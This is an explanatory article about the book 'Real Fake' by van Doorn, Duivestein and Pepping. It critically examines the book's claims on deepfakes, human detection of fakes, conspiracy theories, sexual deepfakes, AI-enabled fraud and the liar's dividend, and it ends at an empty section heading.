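# "Real Fake" by Menno van Doorn, Sander Duivestein and Thijs Pepping: a book on deepfakes and synthetic media

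## The book, its authors and its basic terms

*Real Fake: Playing with Reality in the Age of AI, Deepfakes and the Metaverse* is a book about media that artificial intelligence (AI) makes or alters. Three Dutch trend researchers, Menno van Doorn, Sander Duivestein and Thijs Pepping, wrote it at VINT, the research institute of the IT company Sogeti. It came out in English and Dutch in October 2021. Much of it concerns deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered video, images or sound showing a person doing or saying something they never did. The authors see such media as the latest form of an old human habit, playing with reality, and they expect more good than harm from them, provided that people agree on rules.

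*Real Fake* is a trend book, not an academic study. It interprets cases from advertising, gaming, politics and internet culture using ideas from sociologists, historians and philosophers. The source list that the Dutch publisher, Bot Uitgevers, put online ranges from Johan Huizinga's 1938 study of play, *Homo ludens*, and Erving Goffman's sociology of self-presentation to a 2010 blog post called "even if it's fake it's real".

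### Publication and editions

In *Issue #36* of the institute's newsletter, Pepping (2021) gave 15 October as the release date of *Real Fake*, his book with van Doorn and Duivestein. One bookseller dates the e-book to 30 September. Both dates are in 2021, although Duivestein (2022) announced the book again the following May, in *Issue #64*, in nearly the same words, giving the day and month but no year.

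In August 2021, *Issue #24* (Pepping, 2021) still gave the book's subtitle as "Playing with Reality in the Age of Artificial Intelligence". The final version added deepfakes and the metaverse, a shared virtual world in which people would work, shop and play. That autumn, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Satya Nadella of Microsoft both announced plans to build a metaverse, and *New Book Alert* (van Doorn, 2021) called the book well timed, "to say the least". The English edition has a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and share the whole text free for non-commercial purposes, as long as they credit the authors and don't change it.

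The Dutch version is titled *Echt Nep*, literally "real fake". Some months before publication, the institute's newsletter, SogetiLabs' *Issue #19*, billed it as "a positive book" about deepfakes, conspiracy theories and similar topics. A reissue followed in 2024. It has the same four parts and fifteen chapter titles, but a new introduction replaces the original foreword and prelude. The authors admit there that they had never really thought about updating the book, since they were already adding new cases to their talks. They believe OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the book a second audience. The new introduction opens with the family photograph that Kensington Palace published in March 2024 and that news agencies withdrew once people noticed the editing. In it, the authors also assure readers that human beings wrote the whole book.

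### The authors and their employer

Van Doorn directs VINT (Vision, Inspiration, Navigation, Trends), where Duivestein and Pepping worked as trend analysts. According to the bookseller's notes, van Doorn comes from consumer psychology and the study of advertising, Pepping studied at the Dutch University of Humanistic Studies, and Duivestein is also a public speaker, internet entrepreneur and columnist. The notes mention no training in machine learning for any of them, which fits a book that is mostly about what people do with the technology.

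Sogeti set up VINT in 1994 to inspire organisations about new information technology and its effects, according to *Menno van Doorn*, a SogetiLabs web page that collects the institute's reports. A committee of business people and academics chose the research topics and monitored quality for one of the older reports on that page. Sogeti is part of the Capgemini Group, according to the notes to *Playing With Reality*, a Sogeti podcast that van Doorn hosts.

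Sogeti, the authors' employer, sells IT services to companies and public bodies, and van Doorn hoped the book would be a useful guide for "organizations, institutes and individuals". Sogeti therefore gains if readers conclude that synthetic media are important, promising and in need of expert guidance, which is roughly what the authors tell them. This does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine the evidence for the optimistic parts closely, and some of that evidence is thin. In the preface, van Doorn, Duivestein and Pepping point to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which was betting heavily on the combination of social media with AI. The bet reflects where the firm hoped to make money and is weak evidence that the public will benefit.

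The preface also explains why a company should care about a book on fakery. The authors write that people follow events through screens, where the events reach them as stories, such as a news clip, a professor's statement, a TED talk or a WhatsApp message. They call this mix of events, media accounts and interpretation a "storyworld", and they claim that brands win and lose their reputations in storyworlds and not in "so-called reality". They even write that life itself takes place there. The more modest claim that opinions about distant events depend on how media present them is hard to dispute, and it is enough to support most of what they say.

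### Earlier books and the Oxford meeting

*Real Fake* is a sequel to two earlier works. The first is *Me the Media* (2008), which van Doorn and Duivestein wrote with Jaap Bloem, according to Silicon Republic's *Can traditional media survive the third media revolution?* (Van Doorn's announcement of *Real Fake* dates the earlier book to 2007, but *Real Fake* itself and Pepping's newsletter both give 2008.) It was about the move from mass media to what its authors called a "media mass", in which everybody has a voice. At the symposium for that book, they asked several hundred people who was on Twitter, and three raised their hands. The authors measure later changes against 2008, when users uploaded ten hours of video to YouTube every minute and Facebook had 100 million users. By the time of *Real Fake*, those figures had risen to 500 hours and 2.4 billion users.

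The other predecessor is *Digital Happiness*, a series of four reports on how technology can serve human well-being. *The Happiness Advantage* presents happiness as a new field of competition between companies. *The Synthetic Generation* is about people born into digital media and their trouble telling real from fake. *Utopia for Executives* urges businesses to find a purpose beyond profit. Between the two predecessors, the authors had become disillusioned with social media. They had written about addictive timelines in *The App Effect* (2010) and then about lost concentration in *The Dark Side of Social Media*, and they came to regard decisions about technology as ethical decisions. *Real Fake* is therefore hopeful without the innocence of 2008. They hold that a society can steer technology.

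Work on the book took two years. Van Doorn traces its start to a meeting in Oxford with a team assembled by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information then at the university. The meeting led to the book's protagonist, "Homo Syntheticus", the human being as storyteller and player who can now use AI to shape reality. Van Doorn describes this figure as an actor in the theatre of one's own life. Floridi (2018) had already written about deepfakes and what he calls "ectypes", copies that keep a special tie to their source, as a wax impression does to the seal that made it. "Real Fake" also takes up the idea of ectypes.

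### Synthetic media, light and heavy

The central term in the book is "synthetic media". Real Fake defines it as digital artefacts that AI produces by creating or manipulating data and media, and lists images, sound, text, video and virtual experiences. Material counts as synthetic media if AI plays any part in making or editing it.

By that definition, nearly everyone with a smartphone already uses synthetic media. The camera finds faces, corrects the colours and steadies the video. Zoom smooths out wrinkles. Microsoft Teams changes the room behind the speaker, and it can remove the rustle of a colleague's bag of crisps while keeping her voice. Van Doorn and his co-authors call these the "light" forms. The "heavy" forms are deepfakes that viewers cannot tell from real footage, computer-generated art, virtual-reality worlds and virtual humans that people can interact with.

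"Light" and "heavy" describe how much the AI does, not whether anyone is harmed. Real Fake gives the heavy example of Bruce Willis, who agreed to appear as a deepfake in Russian telephone commercials, speaking perfect Russian without leaving home. He was paid, by the book's estimate, probably one to two million dollars. The same technique is used to put a woman's face on a pornographic performer's body without her consent, one of the cruellest uses the book describes. At the lighter end, it mentions people who ask surgeons to make them look like their filtered selfies.

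This definition is so broad that "Real Fake" can correctly say synthetic media are everywhere and mostly harmless, but that is largely because it includes noise filters and colour correction. A reader worried about forged video of a politician learns nothing from the harmlessness of background blur. When the book makes a general claim about synthetic media, it helps to check which end of this range the examples come from.

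### Making a deepfake, then and now

The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when an anonymous Reddit user pasted the faces of famous actresses and singers into other footage. Griffith Review's *The future is hackable* attributes the realism of such videos to generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which was the usual explanation in 2021. VINT had devoted an earlier report, *Infinite Machine Creativity*, to GANs.

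A GAN consists of two neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. The first, the generator, turns a string of random numbers into an image. The second, the discriminator, receives either a real photograph or one of the generator's images and outputs a probability that the image is real. After each round, an automatic procedure adjusts the discriminator so that its probabilities become more accurate, and adjusts the generator so that its images score higher. Formally, with *D* for the discriminator, *G* for the generator, *x* for a real image and *z* for the random input, training looks for

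$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The expression is large when the discriminator sorts real from fake correctly, so training adjusts the discriminator to increase it and the generator to decrease it. If training goes well, the generated images become so similar to photographs that the discriminator does no better than chance.

Many face-swapping programs used a slightly different design, with one network that reduced any face to its expression, angle and lighting, and two more that rebuilt a face from that summary, one for each person. To swap faces, the program summarized footage of the first person and passed the result to the second person's network, which produced the second person's face with the first person's expressions. Programmers often added a discriminator to sharpen the result.

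Diffusion models have since displaced GANs for most image and video generation. To train one, engineers add random noise to real pictures in small steps and adjust a network until it can predict the noise. The finished model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by a written request, until a picture remains. Some newer systems instead build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a text. In 2021 a good face swap usually required many pictures of the target and long training on a powerful computer, but now a sentence or a single photograph is often enough. The book's technical vocabulary is therefore dated, as the authors concede in the 2024 introduction, where "generative AI" replaces GANs and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Their definition of synthetic media still holds because it mentions no particular method.

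### Four media revolutions

*Real Fake* presents synthetic media as the fourth media revolution, after the printing press, radio and television, and the web with mobile devices. The first three come from the authors' earlier work. SogetiLabs' *Mobile / Social* summarises *Me the Media* as a book about the web as the third great revolution, after print and broadcasting.

They write that the earlier revolutions spread knowledge to more people and moved information faster, while the fourth spreads the ability to create. Convincing film effects once required a studio, but now anyone with an app can produce them, so creativity has gone "from Hollywood to the home". This brings what they call malleability, meaning that everyone can adjust reality, or at least the digital part of it, to their liking and share the result.

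The drop in the cost and skill required is real, and since 2021 it has spread far beyond face-swapping apps. The scheme is less rigorous as history, because the authors give no test for what counts as a revolution. In the same passage they announce the beginnings of a fifth, "crypto media", in which people use blockchains (shared digital ledgers) to own pieces of internet culture such as the cartoon portraits of the Bored Ape Yacht Club. By 2024 they wrote that crypto art had slowly dropped out of view. The sequence is more useful for describing what is new about synthetic media than for predicting what comes next.

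### Four questions

Each of the book's four parts starts from a question that the authors ask Google, as a person puzzled by the news might. In the 2024 reissue, they ask ChatGPT the same questions.

In Part 1, van Doorn, Duivestein and Pepping ask whether the distinction between real and fake is disappearing. They answer that shades are appearing between the two. In Part 2, they ask why fiction so often prevails over facts, and they discuss conspiracy theories and "reality bubbles", closed sets of beliefs and sources that leave the people inside them hardly able to talk to outsiders. They maintain that the brain is doing its job in such cases, which is to find arguments and open a dialogue with others, and they reject the view that it is simply failing.

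Part 3 is about how people use synthetic media to tell new stories. It begins with the economist Robert Shiller's idea that popular stories affect economies, then covers memes, virtual humans and experiences in which the audience takes part. Part 4 is about how people can restore their relationship with reality. The authors review media critics' warnings and set out remedies, including a "reality ethics" that would make synthetic media serve human happiness.

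In *Echt nep*, the 2021 Dutch edition of van Doorn, Duivestein and Pepping's book, the part on new stories fills about a hundred pages, and the part on dangers and remedies fills a little over sixty.

Andrew Keen, a technology entrepreneur and writer, wrote the foreword to the original editions. He writes warmly about the book, though he counts three questions rather than the authors' four. He agrees that people are storytellers and players, but adds that they also long for certainty and want to know what is true, a trait he thinks may conflict with the other two.

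## Is the difference between real and fake disappearing?

Van Doorn and colleagues answer no, or at least not in the way the question suggests. They think the space between real and fake is filling up with intermediate cases, "a continuum of nuances", and that people revise what they call real or fake as they play. These cases include a portrait that a phone has automatically brightened, which isn't quite a fake, and a deepfake that an actor has agreed to and been paid for, which isn't quite a lie.

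Van Doorn, Duivestein and Pepping base their optimism about this on four claims. They argue that people have always altered the record of events, that they do so because play and storytelling are part of human nature, and that AI now gives everyone much stronger tools for it. They also claim that people are generally good at telling real from fake and will eventually learn to recognize the new shades in between. The last claim matters most for anyone worried about deception, and most of the evidence is against it.

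### Four kinds of reality

"Real Fake" starts from the old division between objective reality, which exists whether or not anyone is looking, and subjective reality, which happens in the brain. It divides objective reality into physical reality (mountains, bridges, people) and "synthetic reality", its name for the digital environment. It divides subjective reality into each person's feelings, intuitions and prejudices, and the fantasies and beliefs that a whole group shares. The book's diagram places augmented and virtual reality where the physical and the synthetic meet.

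*Real Fake* takes the unusual view that the digital world is objective, because it persists. A document in Microsoft Teams is still there after everyone has forgotten it, and people can return to a virtual place and find the same things in it. The digital world differs from the physical one in how easily people can change it. Anyone building a cycle path has to reckon with gravity, erosion and possibly the authorities, while in synthetic reality a person can fly or look like Johnny Depp.

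This works for files, but a file can exist without what it shows being true. A forged video of a minister taking a bribe is objective in the book's sense, even though the bribe never happened. The diagram doesn't show how a picture relates to an event, which is what people are usually asking about when they ask whether a video is fake.

The idea of a collectively imagined reality owes much to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argues that humans cooperate in large numbers because they believe in shared fictions such as money, nations and companies. Harari called humans a "post-truth species". "Real Fake" describes a "post-reality species" and calls synthetic media its candy store. This species includes Homo Syntheticus, the book's name for a human who tells stories and plays with AI tools. But money is an awkward example for the book's argument. A banknote has value only because people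 agree that it does, yet a counterfeit is still a fake. If everyone could print convincing counterfeits, the agreement would soon break down. Because humans live by shared fictions, they may need to tell genuine from forged more than other creatures do.

### Authentic copies and false information

*Real Fake* describes cases between real and fake as "ectypes", a term it takes from Floridi's *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes and a Future of Ectypes* (2018). Floridi asks whether an artefact comes from its claimed source, and whether its maker produced it in that source's authentic way. Leonardo's Mona Lisa meets both conditions, Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers meet neither, and an ectype meets only one.

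One of his examples is a "Rembrandt" by Microsoft and the Rembrandt House Museum. An algorithm analysed the painter's known works and found his most common subject, a white man of thirty to forty with facial hair, a hat, a collar and dark clothes, facing right. It also worked out the style and brushstrokes, and a 3D printer reproduced the layers of paint. The style is more or less Rembrandt's, but he never conceived the picture. The reverse case is the speech that John F. Kennedy was on his way to give in Dallas when he was assassinated. Fifty-five years later, software that had analysed 831 recordings of Kennedy used a synthetic voice to read the words he would have spoken.

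Floridi adds that people usually know when they are dealing with an ectype, and he treats deepfakes as the use of the same technology to cheat. "Ectype" is therefore a good name for an honestly labelled copy, but the concept does little to soften the difference between labelled and unlabelled copies.

The book uses more ordinary terms for copies that mislead. Misinformation is false material that people spread believing it is true, such as a wrong caption or satire that someone took seriously. Disinformation is false material that someone deliberately fabricated or manipulated. Malinformation may be entirely true, such as private emails that someone publishes to do harm. The chapter also counts six types of false information and cites a paper by Tandoc, Lim and Ling. *Defining “Fake News”* reviews 34 academic articles from 2003 to 2017 and identifies six uses of the term: satire, parody,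 fabrication, manipulation, advertising and propaganda. It sorts these by how factual the material is and how far its maker means to deceive. Like harmless satire, propaganda can be largely factual, but its makers may still intend to mislead.

### Two altered photographs

Chapter 1 opens with a picture of General Ulysses S. Grant on horseback at his Civil War headquarters in City Point, Virginia. Levin Corbin Handy published it in 1902. According to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's page *General Ulysses Grant at City Point*, Handy combined three negatives from 1864. The head comes from an informal portrait of Grant, the body belongs to another Union general, Alexander McDowell McCook, and the background is a camp for Confederate prisoners. In *Solving a Civil War Photograph Mystery*, the Library of Congress teaches visitors to notice that the head meets the body at an odd angle.

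The other picture, which opens the book's 2024 introduction, is the Mother's Day photograph of Kate Middleton, the Princess of Wales, and her children. The palace meant it to calm rumours about her health. Internet sleuths counted at least eighteen oddities, including a sleeve that didn't line up and a zip that vanished. A day later the princess said she had edited the picture herself.

The Grant picture belongs with the forged Vermeers under Floridi's two tests, because no camera at City Point recorded that rider and the picture was not made in a single exposure. The Middleton picture is closer to the Kennedy speech. It came from the palace and showed the family it was supposed to show, but somebody had altered the image. Both pictures count as manipulation in Tandoc, Lim and Ling's scheme. Whether either is disinformation depends on what its maker intended, but a person who posts the Grant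 picture in good faith today is spreading misinformation, whatever Handy intended when he made it in 1902.

Real Fake also uses its own terms loosely in the case of the princess. It reports that she used Photoshop, but then calls the result AI manipulation and says the royal house has begun using deepfake tools. Nothing in its account shows that AI was involved.

The continuum holds up fairly well in these cases as a description of how much somebody has changed a picture. Grant's picture is far along it, and the princess's only a short way. But the news agencies that withdrew her picture had to decide whether it met their standard for a record of events, which is a yes-or-no question. Hardly anyone would have minded the same picture on a Christmas card, but the public had wanted proof that the princess was well, so even small edits did great damage. What counts as fake therefore depends on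 what the person showing a picture has promised, and much of the ambiguity disappears once that promise is clear.

### What old fakes can show

Fakery is old. Ramses II had the Battle of Kadesh recorded as a glorious victory, though he narrowly escaped capture by the Hittites. In 1835 the *New York Sun* reported that the astronomer Sir John Herschel had discovered bat-like people on the moon. The hoax took several weeks to be exposed, and the newspaper never retracted it.

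*Real Fake* wrongly calls the Grant composite the first photograph "that we know for sure to have been edited", a claim that also appears in the 2021 Dutch edition and the 2024 reissue. Edited photographs are known from more than half a century earlier. Collector Daily's *Faking It*, a review of an exhibition of manipulated photographs at the Metropolitan Museum, lists works by Calvert Jones from 1846, Édouard Baldus from 1851 and Gustave Le Gray from 1856–57. Jones had inked out an unwanted friar on a negative, and Le Gray joined separate negatives of sea and sky. The exhibition's curator, Mia Fineman, said in PBS's *What Did We Do Before Photoshop* that most of the earliest manipulations made up for the technical limits of the new medium, though others, such as the fake decapitations she called the "LOLcats of the 19th century", were open jokes.

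The mistake doesn't weaken the argument. If anything, Fineman's examples support it better than the Grant example does, because Le Gray's skies make a picture less literal but arguably more faithful to what he saw.

The implications of this history for the present are less clear. The Kadesh fake required a pharaoh, the moon people hoax required a newspaper, and the Grant photograph required a man with darkroom skills and three suitable negatives. In *Trailer Real Fake*, Pepping (2021) concedes that playing with reality has never been "so easy and believable as now". In *A History of Fake Things on the Internet*, Scheirer also sees a break with the past. He compares internet memes with Greek vases, which potters made in the hundreds of thousands and often painted with comic versions of the myths, but he thinks ordinary people could not remix material at scale until they had the internet and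 accessible software.

Scheirer otherwise supports the case that van Doorn and his co-authors make. Herodotus reported ants in Persia that were bigger than foxes and dug up gold, and Scheirer explains that Greek audiences expected some myth in their histories. He distinguishes a myth, which binds a community together, from a lie, which a person tells to gain a particular advantage, and he thinks most invented material online is closer to myth. That may well be right about memes, but it doesn't apply to a forged video of a politician, which works only if viewers take it for a real recording.

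Philosophers disagree about how much the continuity should reassure anyone. *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* contains the most careful version of the reassuring view, which is that people had to be sceptical of pictures and written reports before photography, that photographic trickery is nothing new, and that deepfakes merely call for the older caution again. This is plausible, but going back to how things were before photography would be a real loss, because for more than a century film and sound recordings let ordinary people check what a distant politician had said without trusting a reporter.

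*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* better explains what has changed. The title refers to a thought experiment about a driver in a county full of painted barn fronts who happens to look at the one real barn. His belief that it is a barn is true, but only by luck, so many philosophers deny that he knows it. A viewer surrounded by deepfakes is in a similar position even when the video is genuine. The paper acknowledged that a sophisticated deepfake usually took longer to make than computer-generated film effects or a doctored photograph, but that limit has since largely disappeared. On this view, the proportion of fakes matters more than their existence, and examples from Egypt or 1835 can't show what happens when the proportion rises.

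Real Fake draws on Huizinga and Goffman for its claim about human nature, which has a similar gap. For Huizinga, play is voluntary, has limits in time and place, and follows rules that the players accept. Goffman described ordinary life as a performance in which people manage the impressions they make, often with the tactful help of their audience. Both accounts fit TikTok filters well, but they don't fit a parent who hears a cloned voice pleading for ransom money, because that parent has not agreed to play.

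The example at the start of chapter 2, The Shed at Dulwich, has the same problem. In 2017 the journalist Oobah Butler used invented reviews to turn a garden shed into London's top-rated restaurant on Tripadvisor. Butler was playing a game, but the people who rang up for a table thought they were booking dinner.

### Whether people can tell

Van Doorn and colleagues write that humans "are generally skilled in distinguishing between fake and real", but people have done poorly when tested. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Alexander Diel and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with about 86,000 participants. On average, people judged correctly 55.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 48.9% to 62.1%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. Average accuracy was 57% for video, 53% for images and 62% for sound.

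Later studies suggest the same. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Thomas Roca and colleagues at Microsoft analysed some 287,000 judgements made by about 12,500 people in an online quiz. Participants were right 62% of the time, and did better with portraits than with landscapes. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), by Katie Gray and colleagues, reports that untrained people with ordinary abilities spotted only 31% of faces generated by a GAN, while "super-recognizers", who have an exceptional memory for faces, spotted 41%.

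A short calculation shows how little such skill helps. Suppose a viewer is right with probability *a*, for real and fake videos alike, and a share *f* of all videos is fake. The probability that a video the viewer accepts is in fact real is

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{a(1-f)}{a(1-f) + (1-a)f}$$

Suppose a viewer has a 55% chance of judging any video correctly, whether it is real or fake (*a* = 0.55). If one video in a hundred is fake, 99.2% of the videos the viewer accepts as real are real, but someone who accepted every video without looking would be right 99% of the time. If half of all videos are fake, the viewer's figure drops to 55%. People who feel that they rarely fall for fakes may be seeing mostly real videos.

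Van Doorn, Duivestein and Pepping have a partial defence, since they also expect people to learn. In Gray and colleagues' experiment, about five minutes of training on typical errors, such as odd hair and the wrong number of teeth, raised scores to 51% for ordinary participants and 64% for super-recognizers. Diel and colleagues found an average of 65% in studies that gave people training, AI support or similar help. But these errors are specific to particular generators, and engineers keep removing them. All these figures also come from older systems than those of late 2026, so viewers would probably score lower today.

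Laboratory tests leave out context. Outside them, a viewer can check who posted a video and whether anyone else has reported the event, and a crowd of amateurs found the flaws in the princess's photograph. But when she announced in a genuine video that she had cancer, some people online called that a fake too. Suspicion doesn't improve people's judgement if they apply it equally to real and false material.

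The book's historical examples give more reason for hope than its claim about people's skill at spotting fakes. After the sensational "yellow journalism" of the late nineteenth century, newspapers emerged that tried to keep fact and fiction as separate as possible, and subscriptions to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* soared during Donald Trump's first presidency. *Real Fake* concludes that people long for realistic news. That seems fair, but readers got it by choosing publishers who checked their facts, and nothing suggests they had become better at spotting hoaxes.

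Elsewhere, Van Doorn, Duivestein and Pepping contradict their claim that people are not naive about telling real from fake. Already in 2021, their category of "heavy" synthetic media included deepfakes that nobody can tell from real footage. They predict that for Generation Alpha, the children born since about 2010, there will be no distinction between virtual and real or "between the fake and the real; it will all be equally real to them". If so, the distinction is fading, at least for that generation. In the 2024 introduction, they write that "deepfake perfection", the moment when nobody can tell fake from real, is near. They admit that people collectively fell for an AI picture of the pope in a white puffer jacket, and describe how a fake photograph of the singer Katy Perry at the Met Gala fooled her mother. A few pages later, they repeat that people are not naive about telling real from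 fake.

Much of this comes from confusing the question of what people should count as real with the question of whether a viewer can tell that a recording is false. *Real Fake* has a point about the first, since a friendship that exists only in a game can be a real friendship. But the sentence about Generation Alpha switches from the first question to the second within a few words. A generation could treat virtual life as fully real and still care a great deal whether a video of their teacher was genuine.

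*De grens tussen echt en nep is definitief verdwenen* ("The line between real and fake has disappeared for good"), a profile of the Dutch entrepreneur Parya Lotfi published in Vrij Nederland in December 2026, gives a blunter answer with the same ambiguity. Lotfi runs DuckDuckGoose, a company that detects deepfakes, and she has in mind the work of criminals, swindlers and troll armies, not clips of a chihuahua wrestling a grizzly. Like Sogeti, she has something to sell, since customers need a detector only if they can't trust their eyes. If the claim means that people can no longer see the difference, it fits the experiments much better than Van Doorn, Duivestein and Pepping's confidence does. But some difference must remain, because deepfake detectors couldn't work without one.

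## The dangers and benefits the authors expect

In the preface, van Doorn and colleagues admit that a shared truth is harder to take for granted when everyone can manipulate reality. They wrote the book during the coronavirus pandemic, and most of their evidence for this came from conspiracy theories. The 2024 introduction adds more recent frauds and political fakes. In both versions, they still predict a "golden future" for synthetic media.

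### Conspiracy theories as a game

The term "conspirituality" comes from a 2011 article by Charlotte Ward and David Voas. They described a worldview that combines a conviction from conspiracy theory, that a secret group controls society or is trying to, with one from New Age spirituality, that humanity is going through a change of consciousness. Conspiracy theory is gloomy and New Age spirituality is hopeful, but Ward and Voas noted that people in both camps think nothing happens by accident, nothing is as it seems and everything is connected. In the combined worldview, believers can also respond to the hidden elite by "waking up".

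To explain why such theories are so absorbing, *Real Fake* compares them with alternate reality games. The designers of these games scatter a story across websites, phone messages and sometimes physical places, and players find the clues and piece them together online. The book's published source list, Bot Uitgevers' *Bronnen*, includes a 2020 *New York Times* article by Charlie Warzel that applied this idea to QAnon. QAnon followers believed that an official called "Q" was leaking hints about child abusers at the top of American politics. Q posted cryptic questions and left readers to work out the answers, so they felt they had made the discoveries themselves.

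The comparison explains QAnon's appeal well, but QAnon had no solution known to its designers, as a game does, so any coincidence could serve as a clue. In July 2020 a Reddit user asked whether the furniture company Wayfair was trafficking children, because some of its cabinets were very expensive and had suspicious names. People then typed product numbers into a search engine after the words "src usa" and found pictures that seemed to confirm it. According to a note in the book, the fact-checking site Snopes found that almost any random number gave similar results.

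None of this required AI, and neither did *Plandemic*, a 2020 film of false claims about the virus that the authors discuss in part of a chapter. Synthetic media mostly supplied supporting details, such as the computer-generated face of "Martin Aspen", the supposed security analyst behind a 2020 dossier on Joe Biden's son Hunter. The dossier's claims would have been the same with a stolen photograph. By 2024 the authors had a more direct example, in which New Hampshire voters received phone calls with a fake Biden voice telling them to save their votes for November.

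They are more worried about reality bubbles. They see these as wider than filter bubbles, where software shows people more of what they already like. The 2024 introduction describes people retreating into a protective cocoon because they fear that familiar norms and truths are giving way.

### Why the authors say the brain isn't failing

Van Doorn and colleagues draw on *Why do humans reason?* (2011), in which the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved for persuading other people and judging their arguments. On this view, confirmation bias, the habit of looking only for support for one's own opinion, is a defect in someone seeking the truth alone but useful to an advocate, whose opponents can present the opposing case. Van Doorn and colleagues therefore do not think that someone who dismisses every fact against a favourite theory has a faulty brain.

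A well-known puzzle illustrates this. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. Most choose E and 4, or only E. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. Only about one person in ten solves the puzzle alone, but most groups solve it after discussion, since people recognize the right argument when somebody makes it.

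This is why the authors deny that the brain is failing. But this kind of reasoning requires an opponent. In a reality bubble everybody argues for the same side, and Mercier and Sperber expect like-minded people who reason together to become more extreme. A person can therefore be badly wrong even when their brain works as evolution shaped it. The authors' claim is about the cause of the problem and gives little reason to think it less serious.

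It does suggest that contact with people who disagree might help. In September 2020 some Dutch celebrities posted videos announcing that they would "no longer take part" in the coronavirus measures. After a public outcry, several backed down and deleted their videos. That fits the theory, though they could have backed down because they were embarrassed, not because they were persuaded.

Mercier gives a further reason for calm in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), another of the authors' sources. He observes that most people who profess a conspiracy theory do very little about it. Many claimed that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive, but only one man arrived with a rifle to free them. In his foreword, Keen wonders whether voters who call the 2020 election stolen believe it literally or are playing a game. The storming of the Capitol is hard to reconcile with either point. Van Doorn,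 Duivestein and Pepping describe that crowd as convinced. When millions profess a belief, a small fraction who act on it can do great harm.

### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

The authors give one sentence to pornographic deepfakes, or "deepnudes", in their opening chapter. They cite a 2020 *Wired* report on a bot that people were using to abuse thousands of women, so they knew the problem was large. This abuse has since become one of the most common complaints about deepfakes.

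The authors' phrase for the spread of creative tools, "from Hollywood to the home", fits a Dutch criminal case. In September 2026 prosecutors decided to prosecute a 74-year-old man from North Holland over deepfake sex videos of dozens of famous Dutch people, including Princess Amalia, the heir to the throne. According to Dagblad010's *OM vervolgt 74-jarige Nederlander voor deepfake seksvideo's* (2026), he made the videos at home and was the central figure in the Dutch section of a site called MrDeepFakes. A newspaper investigation of the site had led to more than twenty criminal complaints.

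The same month, the Manhattan district attorney seized twelve sites with videos of about 1,200 people. *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA* (Bradbury, 2026) calls this the largest known seizure of celebrity deepfakes. A week later, *Duizenden Nederlandse accounts op site vol 'afschuwelijk' online misbruik van BN'ers* (Drimble, 2026) reported that another large site, with hundreds of AI videos of Dutch celebrities, was still running.

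Fifteen women in the Dutch parliament, several of them victims, then called for an easy way to report such images. They said women members face 33 times the risk that men do, according to Hart van Nederland's *Kamerleden slachtoffer van deepfakeporno, roep om meldpunt* (2026). A video can harm its victim even when viewers know it is fake, so victims would gain little from better detection or from the "new nuances" between real and fake that the authors expect people to learn.

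Fraud does depend on deception, and the 2024 introduction gives two cases. Jennifer DeStefano, an American, heard what sounded like her daughter panicking on the phone, then a demand for a million-dollar ransom. Her daughter was safe on a skiing holiday. An employee of the Dutch online bank bunq received a fake video of the chief executive, Ali Niknam, asking for a money transfer, but didn't fall for it. The authors think publicity about such cases makes people more alert, which is plausible, though a frightened parent has little time to think.

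The FBI now counts such crimes separately. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints labelled "AI related", with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025. The average loss in these complaints was about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints, although this doesn't prove that AI made the frauds more effective.

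Deepfakes account for only part of the $893 million, which covers every kind of AI-related crime. PPC Land, a news site, reports losses of over $5 million from "distress scams", in which criminals clone a relative's voice, as in DeStefano's case. The bunq video resembles what the FBI calls business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports losses of over $30 million from such frauds with a confirmed AI component. Together, the two kinds of fraud make up roughly 4% of the AI-related total. SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor, which seems right for AI crime as a whole, since many victims never learn that AI was involved.

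### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing deepfakes exist, a guilty person can also dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend."

The 2024 introduction gives Donald Trump as an example. According to the authors, he appeared on camera that year with blood on his right hand. When journalists asked about it the next day, he denied knowing anything, showed them clean hands and suggested, "Maybe it's AI."

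A little probability shows why the excuse gets better as fakes multiply. Suppose a video shows a politician taking a bribe. Let *r* be the chance that such a video would appear if he took the bribe, and *q* the chance that one would appear if he didn't, because somebody forged it. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{video})}{P(\text{innocent} \mid \text{video})} = \frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})} \times \frac{r}{q}$$

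Suppose the odds of guilt were even before the video appeared, and *r* is 20%. If forgeries are rare and *q* is 0.1%, the video raises the odds to 200 to 1. If *q* is 10%, it raises them to only 2 to 1. Other people's forgeries have then weakened the evidence against the politician without any effort on his part. Several independent recordings would restore much of its strength, since a forger would have to fake them all, which is one reason Trump's explanation was weak.

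The dividend may be smaller than people fear. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno describe experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation regained some support when people had read about it, but mostly not when they had seen it on video. However, the experiments took place before 2023, and convincing fake video was much rarer then.

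The excuse can also protect a reality bubble. In one case from the authors' 2021 sources, a Republican candidate for Congress published a 23-page report claiming that the video of George Floyd's death was a deepfake. She may well have believed it. Because deepfakes exist, someone determined to reject a piece of evidence can always argue that it is fake, and according to Mercier and Sperber, people are very good at finding such arguments.

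### Creative tools and virtual people

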